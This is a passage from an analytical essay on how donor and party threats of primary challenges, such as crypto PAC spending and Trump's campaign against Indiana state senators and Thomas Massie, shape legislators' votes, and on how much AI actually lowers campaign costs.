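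In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether crypto money was linked to 212 House Democrats' votes on the GENIUS Act. They added up crypto contributions to each member and spending in support of them since the 2022 election cycle, then subtracted spending against them. Each extra $1,000 was associated with a 0.2 percent increase in the odds of a yes vote. At that rate, $100,000 would raise a member's chance of voting yes from 50 to about 55 percent. But more than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, which would raise the odds by less than about 2 percent. More conservative Democrats and those from districts with more high-income households were also more likely to vote yes.

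The money that members received can't explain most of the 102 Democratic votes for the GENIUS Act. It is also a poor measure of threat, because a Democrat who voted yes to keep Fairshake from spending against them might never have received a dollar from it. The regression would count that member as someone the industry had ignored. A better test would compare how the same members voted before and after Fairshake became a threat to them individually, but nobody seems to have done this.

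Fairshake helped elect dozens of members of Congress, and Mueller reports that several joined the committees that drafted the stablecoin law. In Ohio, the winner took the seat of the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. The evidence that Fairshake frightened sitting members into changing their votes is much weaker, though it would be surprising if a $200 million fund had no such effect.

Fairshake still had $165 million in May 2026 and had not announced which races it would enter, Axios reported. Unspent money like this can worry many legislators at once, as in Chamon and Kaplan's theory. The reserve also annoyed Republicans, who had championed the industry's bills and wanted help in the midterms. Some donors agreed with them. The Winklevoss brothers, who run the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 but nothing for 2026, according to Molly White. They instead put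 more than $21 million into a new PAC for pro-crypto conservatives. A PAC can't easily threaten members of both parties while relying on donors who want one party to win.

### What if a challenge needs less money?

If AI makes campaigns cheaper, candidates may need donors less, but donors may also be able to threaten more incumbents with the same money. Suppose the cost of a serious House primary campaign falls from $2 million to $1 million. A donor group could then fund twice as many challenges from its reserve, while each incumbent would need $1 million less for a defence.

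The incumbent's saving may not last, because candidates need enough money to compete with their opponents. If a challenger still spends $2 million and gets twice as much campaigning for it, the incumbent has to keep up. Party dues don't shrink either, so a member in a safe seat who raises most of their money for the party would still have to call the same donors.

Donors who get influence by giving to incumbents, including those who want access, are the most likely to lose it if incumbents need less money. Donors who get influence by threatening incumbents are likely to gain, especially if they have a large reserve and care about only one issue. But they will gain little if they lack good candidates rather than money.

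Party leaders may not benefit from stronger threats by donors. Of the 212 House Democrats in the study of the GENIUS Act, 102 voted for it and 110 against. The yes votes were disloyal by Fowler and Fu's definition, because most of the party voted no. To the extent that Fairshake's money influenced those votes, it made members less loyal to their party. Cheap campaigns could have the opposite effect if they freed legislators from their largest donors, since the House members who lost a top donor moved closer to the party line.

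## What happened to Republicans who defied Trump before the 2026 primaries?

A party leader's threat is easiest to study when the leader makes it publicly before a recorded vote and later carries it out, as President Trump did in Indiana. He threatened Republican state senators with primary challenges in late 2025 and backed challengers against them in 2026.

Trump wanted Indiana to redraw its congressional map so Republicans could win all nine of its US House seats, including the two that Democrats held. Republicans had 40 of the 50 seats in the state Senate, and the bill needed 26 votes. But Rodric Bray, the chamber's leader, repeatedly said it lacked support (Smith, 2026, *Bray won't seek another term as Indiana Senate leader after redistricting fallout*). In November 2025 Trump wrote that Bray would soon have "a Primary Problem", as would any politician who supported him. Ballotpedia's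 *Record high number of Republican senators lose Indiana primaries* (2026) quotes a broader warning from before the vote, that anyone who opposed the map would be "met with a MAGA Primary in the Spring".

### Why the threat failed

On 11 December 2025, 21 Republicans joined all 10 Democrats to defeat the bill 31 to 19. Fewer than half of the Republican senators voted for it, despite months of pressure from the president, the vice president, the governor and national conservative groups.

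Only ten of the 21 held seats that were up in 2026, and two of those ten did not run again, so most of the rebels had no primary to fear that spring. But about half of the Senate's seats come up at each election, which means that senators facing voters in 2026 were roughly as likely to vote no as those whose seats were not up until 2028. That fits Fowler and Fu's finding that the date of a primary makes little difference to how members vote.

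The rebels who ran again had some idea of the danger. Jim Buck, a state senator for 18 years, said members of Indiana's congressional delegation had warned that his opponents would bring "money you wouldn't imagine", according to Michigan Public's *After Republicans blocked Indiana redistricting, millions poured in to defeat them*. Buck thought redrawing the map was wrong. Others said their constituents didn't want it, although Trump had won nearly 59 percent of the state's vote in 2024.

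The pressure may also have strengthened some senators' resistance. Several received threats, and someone targeted Greg Goode with "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to a person's home. Mitch Daniels, a former Republican governor, said, "Folks in our state don't react well to being bullied" (Fortune, 2025).

The senators' own leader could also punish them. Liz Brown, who had quit a leadership post to protest the map's defeat, lost the chair of the Judiciary Committee later that month, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana Senate Judiciary chair ousted in wake of redistricting split* (2025).

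### Six of eight incumbents lose

All eight rebels who sought renomination faced challengers. Outside groups worked with Trump's political team to find most of the challengers. Paula Copenhaver, a county party chair, got a call from one of the president's advisers in January. By early March, she and other challengers were posing for photographs with Trump in the Oval Office. Pro-redistricting groups then used the pictures in television ads and mailers.

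Reports of the spending differ because they cover different dates and kinds of advertising. Shortly before the primary, the tracking firm AdImpact had counted nearly $7 million in television ads. The Club for Growth was spending about $2 million more, mostly on mailers, for a total of about $9 million. By election day, AdImpact's figure for broadcast ads had reached $13.5 million, according to Governing's *Trump-Backed Wins Remake Indiana's Political Landscape* (2026). The figure for state Senate races in 2024 was about $250,000.

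Two groups aligned with US Senator Jim Banks of Indiana spent $9 million of the $13.5 million. Bray spent at least $3.5 million from campaign funds he controlled to defend the incumbents. In Spencer Deery's district, Copenhaver's supporters spent about $2.5 million, or nearly $400 for each of the 6,332 votes she received.

Six of the eight incumbents lost on 5 May: Buck, Travis Holdman, Linda Rogers, Dan Dernulc, Rick Niemeyer and Greg Walker. Each of their opponents won at least 56 percent of the vote. Goode won, and Deery led by three votes. In August a recount commission threw out six ballots for Deery that lacked a county clerk's stamp or signature, which put Copenhaver ahead. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision on 10 September and restored Deery's win (Davies, 2026, *Indiana Supreme Court rules Sen. Spencer Deery winner in 3-vote Republican primary*).

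Early reports that five had lost seem to have counted only races in which Trump had endorsed the challenger. The Epoch Times' *Most Trump-Backed Challengers Defeat Indiana Republicans Who Rejected Redistricting* (2026) says that he endorsed challengers in seven of the eight races. Axios' *GOP incumbents fall to Trump-endorsed challengers in Indiana* (2026) names five Trump-endorsed winners, and Niemeyer's opponent isn't one of them. Governing describes all six winners as Trump-endorsed, but also says that he endorsed seven challengers to incumbents. Those claims conflict, because he also endorsed the challengers who lost to Goode and Deery, which would bring the total to eight.

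### The most expensive House primary in history

Defeating Thomas Massie in Kentucky's 4th District two weeks later cost far more. Massie had voted against Trump's tax and spending bill, opposed him on tariffs and the war with Iran, and worked with Democrats to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He was also one of the few Republicans in Congress who openly criticised Israel.

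Massie said his opponents began the campaign nine months before the primary, when "they didn't even have a candidate". MAGA KY, a super PAC started by Trump's strategists, had been attacking him since the summer of 2025. Spending that early may have made the threat more credible, as in the earlier example of a sponsor who pays part of the cost in advance. Massie still didn't give in. Trump's allies then recruited Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL who had never held office, and Trump held a rally for him in March. Gallrein won the primary on 19 May by about 55 percent to 45.

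AdImpact counted $32.6 million in advertising, according to NOTUS's *Out-of-State Money Helped Take Down Thomas Massie*. The previous record for a House primary was $25.2 million, set in the 2024 race that Jamaal Bowman lost. Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* gives a breakdown from about a week before the vote:

| Advertiser | Side | Spending on advertisements |
|---|---|---|
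| MAGA KY | Gallrein | $5.6 million |
| Republican Jewish Coalition | Gallrein | $4 million |
| AIPAC's super PAC | Gallrein | $2.6 million |
| Gallrein's campaign | Gallrein | $1.3 million |
| Massie's campaign | Massie | $5.6 million |
| Kentucky 4th PAC | Massie | $4.6 million |
| Kentucky First PAC | Massie | $0.9 million |

Gallrein's side outspent Massie's by $14.3 million to $10.7 million, according to Axios. But Massie raised more from small donors. Between January and April, he received just over $1 million in contributions too small for the campaign to itemise, compared with about $185,000 for Gallrein. Less than 6 percent of each candidate's named individual contributions came from ZIP codes in the district.

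It is hard to say whether pro-Israel or Trump-aligned spending did more to defeat Massie. According to the final count in Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeats Thomas Massie in Kentucky* (2026), pro-Israel organisations spent $9 million against him and Trump-aligned groups more than $7 million. The two camps overlapped, since the main donors to MAGA KY, a Trump-aligned group, included Paul Singer and Miriam Adelson, whom Massie's allies accused of putting Israel first. Other Republicans could reasonably have concluded that it was dangerous to cross Trump, to criticise Israel, or only to do both.

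Both sides also used AI to make attack ads. MAGA KY's ad showed a fake Massie checking into a hotel while holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. The words "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" appeared on the screen, with a small notice that the ad was satirical and made with AI. About a month earlier, Kentucky 4th PAC had shown Gallrein running away from a Trump rally and then from a battlefield where Trump was still fighting. That ad had no apparent notice, according to WKYU's *AI 'deepfake' ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary*. A 2025 Kentucky law lets candidates go to court over such ads if they lack a clear disclosure, but doesn't ban them.

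### Two senators who had mostly co-operated

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted to convict Trump in the 2021 impeachment trial. He later tried to make amends, and voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. Trump endorsed another candidate anyway, and Cassidy finished third in the 16 May primary. Giving in may have lost him some support. Beaumont, an Associated Press reporter, spoke to a retired physician who voted against Cassidy for not blocking Kennedy.

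Senator John Cornyn of Texas had reliably voted for Trump's agenda, but Trump endorsed the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, a week before their runoff on 26 May. Cornyn became the first Texas senator since 1970 to lose to a primary challenger. Senator Lindsey Graham said holding the seat in November would now be "three times more expensive" for Republicans, according to Axios' *Trump's revenge spree stuns Senate Republicans* (2026).

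These two defeats probably frightened other Republicans, but they may also have made obedience look less worthwhile. A leader who punishes loyal members, or never forgives an old vote, gives the others less reason to comply. In the earlier worked example, a legislator who defied the sponsor faced an expected loss of 10, while one who conformed lost 6 but removed the danger. If the sponsor were instead half as likely to challenge a legislator who conforms as one who defies, conforming would reduce the expected loss by only 5, which isn't worth losing 6.

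### Was it the endorsement or the money?

Jesse Crosson, a political scientist at Purdue University, thinks that in Indiana "the Trump endorsement is worth far more than the money". Crosson told Medill (2026) that this is because primary voters lack the time, interest or information to judge the candidates on their merits. Bray disagreed, saying the money was "very, very difficult to overcome".

Medill also cites Ballotpedia's figure that Trump-backed candidates had won about 95 percent of the primaries decided so far in 2026. This is weak evidence that his endorsement helps candidates win, because a leader can get a high success rate by endorsing candidates who would have won anyway. Trump endorsed Paxton, for instance, after Paxton had already forced Cornyn into a runoff.

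Indiana is a better test because Trump's allies targeted every rebel who was running again, so they couldn't have picked only the weak ones. Ballotpedia counted 16 Republican senators with contested primaries. Six of the eight who had opposed the map lost. Only one of the other eight had lost by the day after the primary, when at most one of their races was still uncalled. A general mood against incumbents can't easily explain that gap.

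The effects of Trump's endorsement and the money are hard to separate because the targeted senators generally faced both. Niemeyer might be an exception. If Trump didn't endorse his opponent, money and the redistricting vote were enough to beat at least one incumbent. The spending ratios give some support to Crosson's view. Deery survived even though Copenhaver's supporters spent about two and a half times what Deery raised, while Massie lost by nearly ten points even though Gallrein's side had only about a third more money than his. Still, two races can't settle the question, especially since Massie had been defying Trump for years.

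The endorsement and the money also made each other more effective. An endorsement does little for an unknown challenger until voters hear about it, and much of the money in Indiana was spent on telling them. Extra advertising would probably have done less for a challenger whom nobody trusted.

Many voters also seem to have agreed with the punishment. A poll in November 2025 found that 90 percent of Indiana Republican voters viewed Trump favourably, according to Michigan Public (2025). One retired veteran told The Epoch Times that he wouldn't vote for anyone who opposed redistricting. But a woman who voted against Walker told the Indiana Capital Chronicle that she also cared about schools, jobs and the economy. The attack advertisements had also criticised the incumbents' votes on gasoline and property taxes. A spokesman for Indiana Democrats suggested that some independents who usually vote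 in Republican primaries had taken Democratic ballots this time. If so, the Republican primary electorate would have been more loyal to Trump than usual.

### Did the AI advertisements beat Massie?

After losing, Massie told NBC that the AI videos against him were "very effective on the boomers" and that the campaign against him had brought uninformed voters into the primary, according to TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign*. He said he had won younger voters overwhelmingly.

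A gap between age groups wouldn't show that the videos caused it, because older Republicans may have liked Trump more or seen more of the ordinary television advertising. Before the vote, Massie said the hotel advertisement could backfire, but he also worried that older voters would believe it. To change the result, the videos would have had to move about one voter in twenty from Massie to Gallrein, in addition to any the rest of the campaign would have moved without them. That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and experiments on AI persuasion are better evidence than a losing candidate's explanation.

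Massie lost even though his allies had made an AI attack ad of their own. Cornyn also lost, after his campaign used AI to show Paxton in a car with two alleged mistresses. At a minimum, having AI tools wasn't enough to save either incumbent once Trump opposed him.

The Kentucky race broke the spending record even with AI videos. In Indiana, a Trump adviser said before the primary that there was plenty of cash both to send a message and to defend Republican majorities in November. Trump could already afford to carry out his threats, so cheaper ads would have added little to their credibility. Cheaper ads would matter more to a sponsor with less money, or if Trump wanted to punish many more people at once.

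### What the punishment achieved in Indiana

The defeats came too late to change the map for 2026, but they seemed to make a new one possible later. Crosson suspected that the number of challengers was deliberate. Nineteen senators had voted for the map, seven short of the 26 needed to pass it. There were also seven Trump-backed primary winners, counting the six successful challengers and Jeff Ellington, who won the primary for a retiring rebel's seat.

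This calculation no longer held after the November election. Focal News' *Indiana Senate Democrats, Republicans Name Leadership and Committee Chairs for 2027 Session* (2026) reports that Democrats increased their Senate seats by half, which means from 10 to 15. Of the 35 Republicans left, 12 should be people who voted against the map: Goode and the 11 whose seats weren't up, if none of them has resigned. If every other Republican supports a new map, it will have 23 votes, and Trump would still need to persuade at least three of the people who defied him in 2025.

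The primaries didn't necessarily cause those losses. During a national Democratic wave, Republicans also fell from 70 seats to 54 in the state House, which had passed the map. *How Hoosier Democrats made big gains in the General Assembly* (Davies, 2026) reports that Mike Murphy, a former Republican legislator, thought many voters were taking out their anger at Trump on other Republicans. Still, the losses left Trump's allies without the votes they had seemed to gain by spending $9 million on advertising.

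The threat had a clearer effect on who led the Senate. On the night of the primary, Bray said he would try to stay on as leader. On 31 July he gave up, citing promises to recruit and fund primary challengers against any senator who backed him. His own seat wasn't up until 2028, and no challenger had to file against any of his supporters. Trump said Bray would have lost the leadership anyway. But in May, Ron Alting, a Republican senator who had voted for the new map, doubted that any attempt to remove Bray would succeed, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Redistricting return, leadership questions loom after Indiana Senate primary shakeup*. The May defeats probably made the new threat believable.

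Chris Garten, a prominent supporter of redistricting, replaced Bray after the election. Garten removed three committee chairs who had supported Bray, as Inside INdiana Business' *Bevy of new Senate committee chairs named* (2026) reported. But he made Goode, who had voted against the map and survived the primary, chair of the Ethics and Higher Education committees.

### Did other states take the hint?

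Trump's allies immediately used the Indiana results to warn other Republicans. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, told legislators to redraw their maps or "face a real risk of losing your seat", according to Fortune (2026).

South Carolina legislators had noticed the Indiana defeats, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and the state House passed a new map. But on 12 May, a week after the Indiana primaries, five Republicans in the state Senate joined all 12 Democrats to block the plan, which fell two votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Trump had called Republican senators to ask for their support, according to SC Daily Gazette's *Senators reject White House push to redraw SC's voting lines* (2026). The governor then called a special session, but more Republicans dissented and the plan failed again on 26 May.

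South Carolina's House members were up for election in 2026 and its senators weren't, which fits the idea that fear of voters mattered. But the primary was only weeks away, probably too late to recruit new challengers, and the two chambers may have differed for other reasons. Several other Republican legislatures redrew their maps. Some had done so before the Indiana primaries, and a week before those primaries the Supreme Court weakened part of the Voting Rights Act, which gave southern states a new opportunity to redraw theirs. It is therefore hard to attribute the later maps to the Indiana primaries.

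### Members with nothing left to lose

Punishing a member of Congress can free that member to vote against the leader. Three days after losing his primary, Cassidy switched sides on a resolution to end the war with Iran, and the Senate voted 50–47 to advance it. Republicans had blocked seven earlier attempts, according to DW (2026). Cassidy said that the administration had not kept Congress informed about the war. That may be true, but the timing suggests that his primary loss also influenced his vote.

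Thom Tillis of North Carolina announced his retirement in June 2025, after Trump threatened to support a challenger. He later held up Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve until the Justice Department agreed to drop an investigation of the Fed's former chair, according to NPR's *They're leaving Congress with nothing to lose, spelling potential trouble for Trump* (2026). Trump's threat kept Tillis out of the next election but left him with a Senate vote for another year and a half. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, four can defeat a bill by voting with the Democrats.

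Cornyn reacted differently to his defeat. Soon afterward, Democrats forced votes on several of Trump's least popular projects, including a fund to compensate people who said the government had persecuted them. The Texas Tribune reported that eight Republicans supported at least one of the Democrats' amendments, but Cornyn supported none. He had spent years in the party's Senate leadership and may simply have agreed with its position. The eight included Jon Husted of Ohio and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who faced difficult races in November. For them, loyalty to Trump could have been a greater electoral risk than defying him.

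There is less evidence about the Republicans who survived. On 23 June the Senate adopted an Iran resolution with votes from four Republicans, including Cassidy. Trump berated the party's senators at lunch the next day, and that night the Senate rejected a nearly identical measure 50 to 47. According to *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), most Republican senators still wanted to placate him. But the two who changed their votes were Cassidy, who had already lost his primary, and Rand Paul of Kentucky, who wasn't up for election in 2026. Cassidy had just received a private briefing from the vice president, and Paul said he wanted to give Trump room to negotiate.

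## What does AI make cheaper in a primary campaign?

AI mainly lowers the cost of making an ad. But in a race as expensive as Thomas Massie's primary, most of the advertising money goes to paying broadcasters, streaming services and websites to show the ad.

### Making the ad

Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital Group told Campaigns & Elections that a conventional television production costs $20,000 or $30,000 (*How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*). With AI, he said, one employee can do the job in a few hours, which makes it affordable for a state house race. His firm now accepts clients it would once have turned down. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*, also in Campaigns & Elections, puts the cost of entry-level production in the hundreds of dollars.

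Much of the saving comes from not having to film anything. In South Carolina's 2026 Republican primary for governor, a super PAC backing Alan Wilson paid for a mock game show in which contestants guessed whether a quotation came from Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’* reports that the ad firm FP1 Strategies generated the studio, audience and contestants in a day, without actors or a weeklong shoot. A sponsor could use the same format to accuse an incumbent of disloyalty. Talk 107.3's *AI Political Ads Hit Louisiana Campaign Trail as 2026 Races Heat Up* (2026) describes a consultant's ad for a Louisiana congressional race in which the only real image was of the candidate and his family.

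Most of these claims come from people who sell such ads, and others come from enthusiasts like the conservative activist Mark Meckler, who says in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) that a skilled user can make a "network quality commercial" in a couple of hours. The claims are still believable, because an AI ad doesn't need actors, sets or camera crews, which are expensive.

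Campaigns may not get the whole saving, because a firm can keep part of it as profit or spend the extra time on better ads. Trent Wisecup, FP1's creative director, writes in *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026) that he used to need about five minutes to write a script a client would approve. He now revises each script until two AI models give it top marks, which has added significant hours to his working week. Someone that experienced already wrote quickly, so AI could save him little writing time, but a challenger with no ad maker would gain more.

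### Everything else a campaign needs

AI does little to reduce the cost of getting on the ballot. State laws set the filing fees and the number of signatures a candidate needs. A chatbot can help with the forms, but voters still have to sign the petition.

AI tools for staff work are very cheap. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* found that a House candidate's committee paid $220.70 for OpenAI's software and a Senate campaign paid $191.88 for AI transcription. A pro-gambling PAC paid Anthropic $2,614. These bills don't show how many hours of paid work the software replaced, and they probably understate AI use, since employees and consultants often have their own subscriptions. In a 2026 survey by the consultants' trade association, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Greenwood (2026),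 in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, lists drafting scripts, recording voiceovers, analysing data and writing fundraising emails among the uses.

Local candidates may benefit most from this, because many can't afford professional help. In another survey, nearly half of about 1,000 local Democratic candidates said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. But many wanted experienced staff and campaign managers. A chatbot can draft a campaign plan, but a first-time candidate will find it harder to tell whether the plan is any good.

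Campaigns are more likely to save money on research. Aaru's software lets them poll AI agents that simulate voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans who have used it say it is much faster and cheaper than traditional polling. Wisecup tests messages on simulated voters and thinks the results rival the best focus groups he has attended. Neither endorsement compares the simulated answers with those of real voters, and primaries are hard to simulate because few people vote and many of them know nothing about the challenger. But a sponsor wouldn't need great accuracy to screen hundreds of districts for weak incumbents, and could then pay for real polls in only the most promising ones.

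AI can write any number of fundraising emails, but it can't increase the number of people willing to give. If every challenger sends more and better emails, many will compete for the same donors. As with the online donation platforms, much of the money may still go to a few well-known candidates.

Labour is part of the cost of contacting voters. A chatbot on a candidate's website can answer questions all night, as one did for the Texas Democrat Colin Allred, but only for voters who visit the site. AI can also write scripts and plan routes for canvassers, but they still have to knock on the doors. Federal rules on consent restrict phone calls made with an AI voice.

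AI also can't supply a credible candidate or a real endorsement. Anyone can now generate a picture of a challenger in the Oval Office, but the Indiana photographs were worth putting in television ads because Trump had endorsed the people in them.

### What the $187 million paid for

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published several counts of ads made at least partly with AI during the 2026 election cycle. The May count is from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September count is from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

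| Count published or ending | AI-made ads | Estimated spending | Average per ad | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | $600,000 | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | $490,000 | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | $620,000 | 27% |

The group had found less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a later count from the journalism institute Poynter, which puts the 2026 total at $187 million.

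The Wesleyan group calculates these sums by adding up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on running each ad. The totals don't measure what the AI work cost or how much campaigns saved by using it. They could rise even if AI saved nothing, as long as campaigns spent more on running the ads.

The totals are also a loose measure of how much campaigns use AI. Many ads carry no label and contain nothing obviously artificial, so the group is sure it misses some. But once it identifies an ad, it counts all the spending on it, even if AI contributed only a few seconds. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI footage can simply replace a stock clip of a handshake.

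Much of this spending had nothing to do with primaries. If the $187 million is comparable with the earlier counts, the total rose by more than $100 million after early September, when nearly every state had already held its primary. Some of that increase may come from older ads that the researchers found late. Even so, the May figure of $19.7 million is a better guide than the $187 million to the primaries that Massie, Cornyn and Cassidy lost.

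### The same saving in four races

Producing an ad conventionally for $20,000 to $30,000 would cost roughly 3 to 5 percent of the $620,000 that sponsors spent on average to show an AI-made ad. It would take about half of a $50,000 budget in a state house race.

The table shows how much more placement a campaign could buy if AI cut the cost of making an ad from $25,000 to $500. It assumes, generously, that the campaign spends its whole budget on making and showing ads. The Kentucky row adds the cost of making 20 different ads, an assumed number, to the $33 million that the Wesleyan group reports for placement there.

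| Race or ad | Total for production and placement | Placement with conventional production | Placement with AI production | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State house race, one ad | $50,000 | $25,000 | $49,500 | 98% |
| State assembly race, one ad | $200,000 | $175,000 | $199,500 | 14% |
| Average AI-made ad | $645,000 | $620,000 | $644,500 | 4% |
| Kentucky's 4th District, 20 ads | $33.5 million | $33 million | $33.49 million | 1.5% |

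The $620,000 average is probably more than a typical ad gets, because a few large buys can pull it up. If 20 of the 220 ads accounted for $100 million, the other 200 would average $185,000, and conventional production would be 11 to 16 percent of that. The saving would still matter a great deal in a small race and very little in a famous one.

Cheaper ad production therefore leaves state legislators more exposed to primary challenges than members of Congress. Campaigns & Elections gives the example of $200,000 state assembly campaigns, which often couldn't justify the cost of producing two television ads. These campaigns can now afford the ads and show them on streaming services instead of buying broadcast time across a whole city. Indiana's state Senate races were also cheap before Trump's allies got involved.

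### Does airtime absorb the savings?

Political advertisers spent a record $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 cycle, the first time that spending in a midterm cycle exceeded spending in a presidential one, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). Broadcasters have limited airtime to sell, so if every campaign spent its AI savings on more of it, some of the money would just raise the price.

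At present the savings are too small to do much of that. If each of the 220 ads in the October count saved its sponsor $25,000, the total would be $5.5 million, or about one dollar in every 2,000 that political advertisers spent. Campaigns have to worry instead about airtime getting more expensive for other reasons. A 4 percent rise in the price of placement would cost the sponsor of an average AI-made ad about $25,000, canceling the entire production saving.

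Sponsors also often pay more for airtime than the incumbents they want to remove. US law entitles candidates to the lowest rates that broadcasters offer, while super PACs pay the market rate. Political Wire's *Democrats Get More Bang for Their Ad Buck* (2026) gives figures for nine competitive Senate races through September. Republicans, who relied heavily on outside groups, spent $563 million to run about 290,000 ads, while Democrats spent $375 million to run about 250,000. Republicans therefore paid roughly $1,940 per showing, 29 percent more than the $1,500 Democrats paid.

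At those prices, a super PAC would need about $800,000 to match $620,000 of advertising by a candidate. The extra $180,000 is around seven times what it would save by making the ad with AI. The comparison is rough because the two parties may have bought time in different places and on different programmes. Democrats had super PACs too, so the price gap between groups and candidates could be wider than the gap between the parties. The challenger's own campaign also gets the low rate, but it can't accept unlimited donations from the sponsor.

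The disadvantage matters because outside groups pay for much of the advertising in contested primaries. In the last two weeks covered by the Wesleyan group's May report, these groups accounted for 77 percent of ad spending in Massie's district and 93 percent in the Texas district where longtime Democratic incumbent Al Green faced a runoff.

### How much cheaper is a whole challenge?

Suppose the $2 million challenge in the earlier example is for a House seat, and the money divides as follows. The budget is invented, except for the cost of six conventional ads at $25,000 each, and the AI column allows for large savings on staff and research.

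| Part of the campaign | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot access and legal work | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff, including writers | $200,000 | $130,000 |
| Research and polling | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Production of six ads | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Fundraising | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Mail, calls and canvassing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Airtime and online placement | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
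| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 |

AI cuts the total cost of the challenge by 15 percent, even though it nearly eliminates the cost of production. A sponsor who values the challenge at $1.5 million still wouldn't pay for it. If AI did all the staff work, research, production and fundraising for free, the cost would fall to $1.45 million and the threat would only just become credible.

A smaller saving can still sway a legislator who doesn't know how much the sponsor would pay, like the one in the earlier example who gave in at $1.7 million. AI would have changed that vote through a threat the sponsor didn't intend to carry out. For this to work, the legislator must believe that challenges have become cheaper, and publicity about AI ads may help spread that belief even where the real savings are small.

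### Can AI turn a weak challenger into a viable one?

Cheap production can let a challenger with less money run a campaign that used to need $50,000, which is Fowler and Fu's threshold for viability. It doesn't raise money, so it can't directly move a challenger past that threshold.

Suppose a challenger raises $30,000. If the campaign spends $25,000 making a conventional ad, it has $5,000 left to show it. If it makes the ad with AI for $500, it has $29,500 left, as much as a challenger who raised $54,500 and made a conventional ad. Fowler and Fu's method would still classify the challenger who raised $30,000 as weak, although the incumbent would face about as much advertising from either one.

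But $29,500 buys only about 20 showings at $1,500 each, the average for the Democratic side in those Senate races. It might buy more in many primaries, which take place in cheaper markets, and campaigns can use streaming ads to reach a single district without paying for the whole region. It would still fund only a very small campaign against a House incumbent. Passing the threshold may not frighten incumbents much either, since viable challengers seem to have little effect on roll-call votes.

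The $50,000 may also matter as a sign of support, since a challenger who raises that much has usually persuaded a number of people, or at least a few rich ones, to donate. A professional-looking ad used to be weak evidence of the same support. Now that almost anyone can make one, an incumbent has less reason to be alarmed by it and more reason to look at the challenger's donors and endorsements.

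### Rules on AI ads and calls

There is almost no federal law on AI in political ads, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). But Greenwood counts 30 states that require some kind of disclaimer, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a count of at least 29 that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads. Many of these laws are looser on obvious satire, such as a mock game show.

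Adding a disclosure line to an AI ad costs almost nothing. The main expense is legal work, because a sponsor who wants to threaten incumbents in ten states may have to check ten sets of rules, and opponents can use those rules to challenge an ad. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked a required disclosure.

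Other laws barely cover primary threats against members of Congress. Texas has restricted deceptive deepfakes since 2019, but only in state races, within 30 days of an election, and if someone can prove an intent to deceive. The law didn't cover the AI attacks that Cornyn and Paxton exchanged in their Senate primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported before that primary that a broader Texas bill, which would have required disclosure in ads that use AI, had not become law.

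In the Wesleyan group's October count, 27 percent of AI ads carried a disclaimer, down from 48 percent in May. The drop may partly reflect how the researchers searched, rather than growing disregard for the rules. In May they found AI ads mostly through news reports and the disclaimers themselves, and had only just begun checking other ads. As they checked more, they were bound to find more unlabelled ones. Some of the unlabelled ads also ran where no law required a label.

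In July 2026 a senator introduced the *AI Ads Act* (2026), which would clarify that existing federal bans on fraudulent fundraising and on falsely claiming to speak for a campaign cover AI-generated content. The bill would probably not affect an attack ad by a super PAC that identifies itself as the sponsor.

Phone calls face a much stricter rule. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days. The commission ruled that they count as artificial voices under an existing telephone law, which generally requires the consent of the person called. It later fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million.

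The need for consent to AI calls is a bigger problem for a new challenger than for an incumbent, who may already have years of supporters' phone numbers and permission to call them. AI could hold thousands of phone conversations at once for very little money, but a challenger can't legally use it to call most of the voters who haven't heard of them. Human volunteers can still call those voters and read from an AI-written script.

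## Does AI campaigning move primary voters?

Cheap campaigning frightens incumbents only if they might lose votes to it. AI systems can now change people's minds in a text conversation better than skilled human persuaders can, but a campaign first has to get voters to talk to the AI, and most won't. It is also unclear how well findings on persuading people about policies, or about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, apply to a choice between two candidates of the same party.

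### Why primary voters may be easier to persuade

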